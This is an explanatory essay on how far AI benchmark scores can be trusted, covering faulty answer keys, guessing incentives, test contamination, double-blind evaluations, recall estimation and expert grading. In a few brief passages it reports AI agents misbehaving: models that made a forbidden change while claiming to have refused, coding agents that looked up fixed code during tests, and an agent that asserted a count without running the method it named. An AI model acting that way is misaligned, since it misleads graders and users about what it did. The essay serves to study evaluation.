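*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any others. The others cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It failed the task because the answer key required $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

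*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found such faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. Agents could still pass some of those tasks, but the faults kept airline scores below about 70% and retail scores below about 92%, however good the agent. Many instructions were also too vague. For example, one customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had several on file.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues audited the airline tasks before they knew of Cuadron and colleagues' work, and found faults in 25 (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Of the 29 tasks that at least one of the two audits listed as faulty, 20 were on both lists, so even careful people disagree about which tasks are sound.

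When Kirgis and colleagues removed their 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents had averaged only 1.6% on the removed tasks. Part of the rise comes from how the auditors searched. They started with tasks nearly every agent failed and looked for faults only in failed runs. Their method wouldn't have caught an agent that passed by matching a wrong answer key.

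Two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did the audit. They found 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, respectively, but also flagged 12 and 9 that the human auditors considered sound. AI can therefore shorten the list of tasks for people to check, but deleting everything it flags would remove good tasks too.

### Real failures under the noise

Once models score about 95% on a benchmark, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was justified. They sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks, inspected every one that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

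Faults in the benchmark caused 77% of the average model's errors on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. Without those faults, its errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3. The share was 48% on GSM8K, another set of school problems, but only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Developers were therefore right that faulty benchmarks caused many of the errors, but nearly every model still made real mistakes on nearly every benchmark.

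Some of the mistakes had a pattern. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students. The answer is exactly 737, but an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded it up to 738. It made the same mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A developer who dismissed the last 5% of errors as noise would have missed this pattern. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date.

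A small error rate in a benchmark's answer key can hide a large difference in reliability. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 tasks, so that a correct answer to any of those tasks counts as a failure.

| System | Real failures | Failures on the scoresheet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% reliable | 1 | 21 | 97.9% |
| 98% reliable, fails on other tasks | 20 | 40 | 96.0% |
| 98% reliable, fails on the 20 tasks with a wrong key | 20 | 20 | 98.0% |

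The last system fails twenty times as often as the first and scores slightly higher. This could easily happen, because a confusing question can mislead both the person who writes the answer key and the system that answers it. Even without this overlap, a buyer who sees 97.9% can't tell whether the system fails once in 50 jobs or once in 1,000. Running more tasks doesn't help if 2% of the new ones also have a wrong key.

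Automatic checks can also pass work that is wrong. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted 7,384 detectable faults in programs for graphics processors and ran a benchmark's official check on them. The check missed 1,248, about one in six. It missed 23% of the faults that appear only at the edges of the data, mainly because the official test inputs came in convenient sizes that never reached those edges. It missed 79% of the faults in numerical precision because it tolerated small errors by design. If a check catches only 21% of one kind of fault, 3,000 trials with no detected faults put the upper bound on the rate of that kind at about 0.5% rather than 0.1%.

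An agent's transcript can also mislead graders. In Khurdi's experiment, models from one family made the forbidden change while stating that they had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have scored those runs as safe.

### Points for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring teaches models to bluff. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting doubt, and the tenth gave partial credit.

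They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then pays off only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.75 it is 3. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions about supplier contracts. Both know 70 of the answers and have a 40% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One guesses all 30 and gets 12 right, while the other admits that it doesn't know them.

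| System | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 82 | 18 | 0 | 82 | 64 | 28 |
| Admits doubt | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guesser scores 12 points higher, although its user gets 18 wrong answers with no sign of which they are.

Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, since the harm depends on the user and the task. This is true of a benchmark meant for everyone, but a single buyer can calculate its own penalty. In the earlier example, a correct contract review saved $50 and a wrong one cost $600, or 12 times as much. With a penalty of 12, the system should answer only when it is more than 12/13 (92%) sure. If an unanswered question costs nothing, the system that leaves uncertain questions unanswered is worth $3,500,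 while the one that guesses loses $6,700.

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a "hallucination rate" of 61% on this test in May 2026, down 31 percentage points from Gemini 3 Flash. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, not among all its answers. At this rate, a model that got 60 of 100 questions right would have given about 24 wrong answers and declined about 16 times.

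A separate test of this kind may not change much. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because models that express uncertainty will otherwise keep scoring worse on them.

### Questions the model has seen before

Developers can raise a score without making a system more dependable. The simplest way, often accidental, is to train the system on data that includes test material. Zhu found possible signs of this. Agents can also find answers during the test, as they sometimes did on GAIA. Kirgis and colleagues also list coding agents that looked up the repaired version of the program they were supposed to fix.

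Developers can also raise their reported scores by publishing only the best of many attempts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading lab that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better answer, and published the top scorer. Suppose 27 versions all have a true success rate of 90% and the developer tests each on 200 tasks. By luck alone, the best will score about 94%.

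One defence against leaked questions is to keep replacing the tasks. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 77% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a fixed set of real software problems, as of February 2026, but only 36% on SWE-bench-Live, which adds new problems continually. This gap is poor evidence of how much leaked questions inflate scores, because the paper takes the two figures from separate sources and doesn't say whether the same models produced both. The newer problems may also be harder. A fair comparison would run one model, with the same scaffold, on equally difficult problems from before and after its training data ends.

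Another defence is to hide the tasks from the developer. This is difficult with a closed model, because an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a method that hid the questions from Google and the model's parameters from the evaluator (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

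The method depends on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company running it can't read the contents. The chips also sign a fingerprint of the running software, which lets outsiders check that nobody has swapped the program. Google loaded its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into the enclave, and the evaluator loaded its questions. The program ran only after both sides had approved the code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, so neither side had secrets to protect.

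Two organisations ran tests this way. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, used safety questions that the industry group MLCommons had kept in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content.

The secrecy wasn't complete, because AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code and Google's own services verified the chip's signature. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but it still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues say that the main cost was now legal agreements and code review rather than computing. They give no scores, so the pilot is evidence that such a test can work, but not that the model did well.

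Even when the questions are hidden, a developer that learns each version's score can pick the best of 27 versions. To prevent this, evaluators would also have to limit how many versions a developer can submit, or publish all the results.

### Failures that no benchmark can rule out

Evaluators can fix many of these faults with more tasks and runs, cleaner answer keys, hidden questions and penalties for wrong answers. A buyer would then have a trustworthy failure rate for the tested tasks, but the buyer's own work may differ from them in ways nobody thought to test.

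Suppose 1% of the manufacturer's contracts are in two languages, the benchmark has none of these, and the system misreads every one. The system could read 3,000 benchmark contracts without an error and still misread 1% of the manufacturer's. Testing it on a sample of the manufacturer's contracts would probably reveal this problem but could still miss a much rarer one. A random sample of 200 contracts has an 82% chance of missing a type that makes up one in a thousand of them.

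Customers also behave differently from one business to another. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline whose customers often argue would therefore have more trouble with GPT-4 Turbo than its score suggests. MLCommons similarly warns that a good result on its own safety benchmark means only that MLCommons has "not identified critical safety weaknesses".

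The law and the contract between the vendor and the manufacturer determine who pays for a failure. If a missed renewal clause costs the manufacturer $50,000, a benchmark score of 99.9% doesn't oblige the vendor to pay any of it.

Test results also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Repeating 3,000 trials after every update would be expensive, so a buyer might test only 200 tasks. If the update had raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, that smaller test would have a 37% chance of finding no failures.

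## Tests of thoroughness: finding what the work left out

A lawyer who checks the manufacturer's table of renewal clauses row by row will catch wrong dates but not missing clauses. Evaluators have the same difficulty, because to score omissions they need a list of what the work should have contained, or at least an estimate of how many items would be on it.

### Precision and recall

Evaluators usually report recall, the share of the correct items that the work found, alongside precision, the share of the reported items that are correct. They often combine the two in a single score, F1:

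F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a report on a supplier contains 10 of the 20 relevant facts and no false claims. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 is 0.67. A second report contains all 20 facts and 20 false claims. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is also 0.67.

The longer report is better for most buyers, because a reader with enough time can strike out its 20 false claims, but nothing in the short report would help them find the 10 missing facts.

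### Estimating what nobody has found

Evaluators can calculate recall directly if they have a complete answer to compare with, as in the earlier example of 30 renewal clauses out of 40. For most real work, nobody has the complete answer, so evaluators have to estimate how much is missing.

Evaluators can estimate how much a system missed by planting defects for it to find. Suppose an evaluator hides 20 defects, such as altered notice periods, in a set of contracts, and the system finds 16. Its estimated recall is 80%. If it also reports 32 genuine defects that nobody planted, the contracts probably contained about 40 such defects, and the system missed about eight of them. But with only 20 planted defects, finding 16 is consistent with a true recall from 58% to 92%.

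The estimate assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. But people tend to plant the kinds of defect they can think of, which are probably easier to find, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

Another method compares two reviewers. Suppose one finds 40 issues, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40 issues, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all issues, the 30 found imply a total of 30/0.6, or 50. This is the same as 40 × 30 / 24. Together the reviewers found 46 different issues, which leaves about four. (Chance alone could put the total as high as 55.)

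The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every issue is equally easy to find. The estimate is biased in a predictable direction when these assumptions fail.

| Problem | Overlap between the lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the obvious issues and miss the obscure ones | Too large | Too low |
| The reviewers share notes or training | Too large | Too low |
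| Each looks for different kinds of issue | Too small | Too high |
| One reports issues that aren't real | Too small for the length of the lists | Too high |

The estimate also can't include issues that neither reviewer can recognise. If the contracts also contained 30 such issues, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 24 and the estimate 50, but the true total would be 80.

Software engineers have used such estimates to decide when to stop inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate. Running an AI system four times is easy, but the runs share their training and probably miss the same defects, so the estimated total is likely to be too low.

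Evaluators can estimate how many items repeated runs have missed with a formula that the statistician Chao published in 1984. If f₁ items turned up exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, about f₁²/(2f₂) items remain unseen. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this formula to repeated samples from language models. It treats the resulting total as a lower bound and notes that its samples are not fully independent.

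### Lists that have to be complete

Some benchmarks use only questions whose full answers the evaluators have already worked out. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 such questions for AI agents that search the web. To answer one, an agent must list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer, and the team resolved any disagreements.

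Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had the highest F1, 81.9, but gave a complete answer with nothing extra on only 66% of the questions. On another 10% it found everything but added wrong items. It found only part of the answer on about 14%, and nothing correct on the remaining 10%. Agents often stopped too early. GPT-5 Pro, for example, found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data for one question, reported that it couldn't open the file and stopped.

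Newer models score much higher. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* gives an F1 of 95.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The share of its lists that were complete could be much lower than 95%, because a system that left two items out of every list of 20 would also have an F1 of about 95.

Longer answers are harder to complete. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks that require whole tables. One is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The answer has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. Even a system with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each cell right would produce a perfect table only 7% of the time.

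The best system, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, produced perfect tables on 5.1% of attempts. Ten people who each worked alone on two tasks, with any tools and as much time as they wanted, produced perfect tables 20% of the time. Across all parts of the test, the AI systems' recall was well below their precision, so missing information was a bigger problem than wrong information. A successor, *DeepWideSearch* (2025), also made the individual facts harder to find, and agents succeeded on 2.39% of its tasks on average. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are out of date.

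Recall also falls as the number of items to find grows. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), the best agent found 41% of the relevant academic papers when there were 5 to 25 to find, but only 28% when there were 151 to 200. A recall figure from a test with 20 suppliers may therefore overstate the recall a buyer with 200 would get.

### When the answer key is incomplete

If the evaluators' answer key is incomplete, a more thorough system can get a lower score. Suppose there are 50 correct items and the key lists 40 of them. A system that reports exactly those 40 gets an F1 of 1.00, while one that reports all 50 gets 0.89 because the grader counts the ten extra items as errors.

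Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, give an example of how easily annotators miss answers. They asked whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that KAF had never hosted one, another found a short series, and a more systematic search later found several longer ones. Wong and colleagues report that several people who check one another's work can complete nearly all of the WideSearch tables. Wu, Wen and colleagues doubt this, because annotators without specialist knowledge are likely to miss the same things.

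*Ko-WideSearch* (2026) reduces the problem by asking only about sets with an authoritative complete list, usually of 8 to 40 members. This makes the scores more trustworthy but excludes much of the work that buyers need, such as finding every renewal clause in a company's contracts, for which no official list exists.

Wu, Wen and colleagues built a test, VERITAS, that works much like planting a defect. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of characters that nobody can turn back into the text. In a simple task, the agent gets a hash and has to find which of Google's models on the website Hugging Face has a name that produces it. The agent can't look this up with a search engine, so it has to list the models and hash each name. An agent that lists 80% of the models has an 80% chance of finding a single target, but only about a 41% chance of finding all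 four if there are four.

On the hardest tasks, which combine seven such searches, GPT-5 succeeded on 20% of attempts, with about 37 searches and page visits per attempt. Gemini 3 Pro made about 135 per attempt and succeeded on 3.3%, so the amount of activity was a poor guide to thoroughness. These low success rates probably exaggerate how much the agents would miss in ordinary work. The hardest tasks require an exactly formatted string, so an agent that found everything still fails if it makes one formatting mistake. VERITAS also deliberately blocks the shortcuts that make a search engine useful.

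### Medical advice that leaves something out

Omissions matter most when someone acts on the work as if it were complete. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced the NOHARM benchmark, which measures harmful omissions in medicine. It contains 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with ten variants of each. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 (very harmful) to 9 (essential). Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or more counts as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as harm by commission.

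In the 2026 results, following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Nearly every system had lower recall than precision.

The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems, but a test that counted only bad advice would record no errors.

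The absolute figures are probably too high for normal practice. The AI grader often marked an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. However, some omissions may have gone uncounted, because eight AI models proposed the possible actions that the physicians rated, and the list may lack actions that none of them thought of.

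*IatroBench* (2026), a separate test, found a similar pattern when it scored six models for harm by omission and by commission. Their average scores for omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for commission. GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission score that the study reports, 0.09, but scored 1.13 for omission. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its system almost never gives harmful advice without telling buyers much about what the system leaves out.

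### Screening thousands of abstracts

A systematic review tries to gather every study on a question, and researchers may have to read thousands of titles and abstracts to find the relevant ones. They increasingly use AI for the first pass, then check the papers it selects. *SESR-Eval* (2025) points out that they can easily remove a paper the AI wrongly included, but may never see one it wrongly rejected. It therefore sets a target of at least 95% recall with about 50% precision. The models it tested generally missed this target.

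Suppose 200 of 8,500 abstracts are relevant. A system that met this target would select 380, 190 of them relevant. Researchers could skip more than 95% of the abstracts but would miss ten relevant studies. Accuracy is useless here, because a system that rejected every abstract would be 97.6% accurate.

Developers can report other flattering measures. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a small model for one review, in which people had rated more than 8,500 abstracts, raised its weighted F1 by 81%. A weighted F1 usually counts each category in proportion to its size, so when most abstracts are irrelevant, it mainly measures how well the model rejects them. A reviewer would need to know the model's recall for relevant studies.

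A second model can check the first one's decisions. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tried this on two reviews. Confidence scores became much more accurate, but recall improved only modestly. The better scores could still help researchers choose which rejected abstracts to read first.

Most studies of this kind measure *relative* recall. As *Optimizing literature search in systematic reviews* explains, nobody knows how many relevant records a database contains, so researchers take the studies in a finished review and calculate what share of them a search finds. If the original reviewers missed 20 studies, a system that misses the same 20 can still score 100%. The two-reviewer method can help estimate this gap, and *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* uses it to judge the completeness of reviews' searches.

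For a new review, researchers could read a random sample of the abstracts the AI rejected, but the sample would have to be large. In the example above, the system rejected 8,120 abstracts. If researchers read 500 of them and found nothing relevant, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. The system could then have missed about 49 studies, and recall could be as low as 80%.

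### Work that only looks thorough

Buyers who can't measure recall may look at how long a report is, how many sources it cites and whether it describes its own checks. All of these can be misleading.

A system may produce a long list by including everything it was unsure about. Gupta and colleagues call this hedging, and separately count answers that contain every correct item plus some wrong ones. For free text, graders can deduct points for length. When Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this, the ranking of models hardly changed, which suggests that the best models weren't winning by writing more. But they had asked for about 200 words in the answers they checked, so there was little excess length to penalise.

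The number of citations in a report doesn't show how thorough it is, because ten citations can all lead to the same press release. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) notes that earlier research distinguishes accurate, comprehensive citation from the mere presence of links. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) follows a scheme for grading research reports that scores comprehensiveness and assesses citations separately. But the comprehensiveness score is a judgement of breadth and depth, so a buyer can't learn from it how many facts are missing.

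Claims of having checked something are easier to test, because graders can compare them with the record of what the system did. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate how many different documents several sources contained, using the overlap between them. The agent named the right method, capture-recapture, but never ran it. It scaled up from a small sample and asserted that one source held 100 documents. An automated critic had the record but not the correct answer, and it flagged that the agent hadn't used the document fingerprints it had already downloaded.

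On its second attempt, with the critic's notes, the agent used the fingerprints. It had found 391 different documents from that source, 336 of them once and 51 twice. Chao's formula estimated the total at 391 + 336²/(2 × 51), or about 1,498 documents, 15 times the original figure.

The record can also show which searches an agent never ran. *DeepSearchQA*, a set of tests by the model marketplace OpenRouter, includes a question about universities that appear in three rankings. The agent answered "Using the QS 2021 lists I could verify" and named Harvard and Yale. It missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford, and the record shows that it never searched specifically for one of the three rankings. It did report only 55% confidence, which should have warned a careful reader.

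This kind of audit needs no answer key, so a buyer could use it on real work if the vendor provided the records. It can show that the system skipped a check, but may not show that the system ran one badly.

### Whether more searching finds more

More searching helps, at least at first. OpenRouter limited agents to 1, 5 or 25 rounds of searching on Gupta and colleagues' questions and counted the complete answers. These are the August 2026 results for two models that used the same search provider, Perplexity.

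| Search limit | Claude Opus 5, complete answers | Cost per question | GPT-5.6 Luna, complete answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 38.9% | $0.09 | 38.0% | $0.01 |
| 5 rounds | 64.7% | $0.44 | 60.0% | $0.03 |
| 25 rounds | 76.5% | $1.69 | 73.0% | $0.10 |

Going from one round to five cost about $1.30 per additional complete answer with Opus, and going from five to 25 cost about $11. Even $11 is cheap if a missing item could cost the buyer thousands of dollars. With 25 rounds, Opus cost about $45 more than Luna for each additional complete answer, but Luna answered only 100 questions at that setting, so the difference in completeness could be due to chance. The agents saw only excerpts from search results, and a product that reads whole pages should do better.

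Repeated attempts also help. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the share of complete answers rose from 67% with one sample to 75% with two and 86% with eight. These figures may count a question as solved when any of the samples is complete. If so, a buyer would still have to work out which sample that was. The agent must also have often failed the same questions again, because independent failures would have given 89% with only two samples.

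Wong and colleagues let one model, Kimi K2, try each table up to 128 times. When they took the best attempt at each table, the F1 score for individual cells approached 80, but fewer than 20% of the tables were perfect. Merging the attempts could fill some gaps, but it would also include the errors from every attempt.

Money may be better spent on using different models. In the NOHARM study, having a model revise advice from another developer's model improved F1 by 2.6 percentage points more than having it revise its own, probably because the models made partly different mistakes. The gain depended on a strong model doing the final review.

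## Expert judgement of finished work

A market report can be accurate and complete but useless to the client because it answers a slightly different question or leaves the answer until page 40. To catch such problems, some researchers show finished work to people who do that kind of work for a living. The meaning of their judgements depends on what they were asked. Even if an expert prefers an AI's report to another expert's, or a client accepts it as a paid commission, the report may not be safe to use without checking.

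### Compared with an expert's own work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs and supplied a finished piece of work for each, which typically took about seven hours. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe one task in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of three such tests for the research institute Epoch AI. In it, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote in Excel for a prospective client.

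Experts from the relevant occupations graded AI work on the 220 public tasks. Each expert saw the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. A comparison took over an hour. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a machine's work could have scored it higher or lower as a result.

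Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables judged as good as the expert's or better. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). Mercor's *GDPval*, a leaderboard for the public tasks, showed a top score of 79.9% in August. That score is comparable only if Mercor graded the work as OpenAI did.

OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October news report by EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it needed 24 turns per task, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But as Brand and Burnham describe this version of the test, an AI judge compares the models' work only with each other's. The test can therefore rank Astra among models, but it doesn't measure how often an expert would prefer Astra's work to another expert's.

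Work that loses to an expert's may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5's deliverables that had lost to a human's. The experts considered about 3% catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis, and another 26% unfit for use. They rated 48% acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and 23% better than it. GPT-5 won about 39% of its comparisons. If all of that winning work was usable, and the rated deliverables were typical of those that lost, about 82% of its work was usable. This estimate is probably too high, because the second group of experts didn't check the winning work for serious errors.

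GDPval's tasks are also more fully specified than office work. The prompt contains all the instructions, so nobody has to ask the client what they meant. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks ask for a forecast or plan for a period that has passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. They expect AI with higher scores to be more useful, but mainly for isolated tasks that someone delegates and then checks.

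### Good enough to accept

Clients usually decide whether to accept a piece of work without a second version to compare it with. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans and animated advertisements, and each comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

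Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable by majority vote. They ask whether the deliverable satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They know which version is the freelancer's because it serves as the reference.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were obvious, with about 36% of deliverables incomplete, 18% containing corrupted files, and some videos running for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, from Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the top score as 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted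 the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, though most projects finished within that limit. If every project had reached the limit, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer's fee, and the client would still have had to work out which deliverables were acceptable.

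Maintainers of open-source software make a similar decision when they choose whether to merge a proposed change into the project's main code. Benchmarks usually skip this step. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, counts an AI's solution as correct if it passes automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the tests.

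The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it.

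METR sorted the refusals by their main reason:

- **Code quality:** the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the change broke another part of the software.
- **Core function:** the change didn't fix the problem or had bugs of its own.

Failures of core function should worry a buyer most, because those changes had passed the tests. Poor style is often easy to fix. A human programmer would normally get comments and a chance to revise, but the AI models didn't, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of acceptable work. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI's changes easier to accept. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

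### Winning 60% of comparisons

Suppose an AI system writes 100 market reports. Experts compare each with a report by a human analyst and prefer the AI's report in 60 cases. Five of the AI's reports contain a serious error, such as a market size that is ten times too large.

The 60% is how often, on average, experts prefer these reports. Of the 40 in every 100 that lost, a client might find 30 adequate, which, with the 60 that won, makes 90 acceptable reports. If experts noticed two of the five serious errors and rejected those reports, three of the 90 would still contain a serious error, and nobody would know which. A company that used 20 of the 90 without checking would have about an even chance of relying on at least one of them.

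Whether the reports are usable without checking depends on what an error costs. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert takes $361 worth of time to do a GDPval task and $86 worth to review an AI's attempt. Suppose these figures apply to the reports, the AI charges $1, a review catches four serious errors in five, and the human analyst makes none. Ignoring repairs, the expected cost per report is:

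| Option | Error costs $1,000 | Error costs $5,000 | Error costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | $361 | $361 | $361 |
| AI, unchecked | $51 | $251 | $1,001 |
| AI, checked | $97 | $137 | $287 |

This calculation depends heavily on the analyst's own error rate and doesn't use the 60% win rate. If analysts also made serious errors in 5% of their reports, the unchecked AI would be cheaper than the analyst however much an error cost. GDPval doesn't measure how often the human deliverables contain serious errors.

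A win rate is also a poor way to detect progress on rare errors. If the developer eliminated all five, the system would win at most five more comparisons in 100. With one comparison on each of 220 tasks, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when an expert reviews each AI deliverable and redoes the ones that would lose to a human's. If H is the cost of the expert doing the task, R the cost of the review, M the cost of running the model and w its win rate, the expected cost is

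M + R + (1 − w) × H.

Running GPT-5 cost 474 times less than paying the expert. With the review and repairs included, though, the work cost about $307 instead of $361, a saving of only 15%. On these terms, a model has to win about 24% of comparisons to save money, so using GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have increased the total cost. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work. It also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

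### How expert graders go wrong

Experts often disagree about whether an AI's work is better than a human's. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, and it averaged 71%.

If every comparison had a right answer, with no ties, and graders made mistakes independently, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time. The majority of three graders would then be right about 92% of the time. But often there is no right answer, because one grader wants a short memo and another wants all the details. Adding graders also won't catch an error that all of them overlook.

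Graders also reward polish. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, which was strongest on layout and formatting, beat GPT-5, which was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a prompt that consisted largely of instructions to check its formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The graders' preference is partly reasonable, since a client would also object to black squares. But a buyer who only needed to paste the numbers into another document might have been better off with GPT-5. Brand and Burnham also note that little is known about what keeps GDPval's graders from judging on superficial qualities rather than on what a paying customer would care about.

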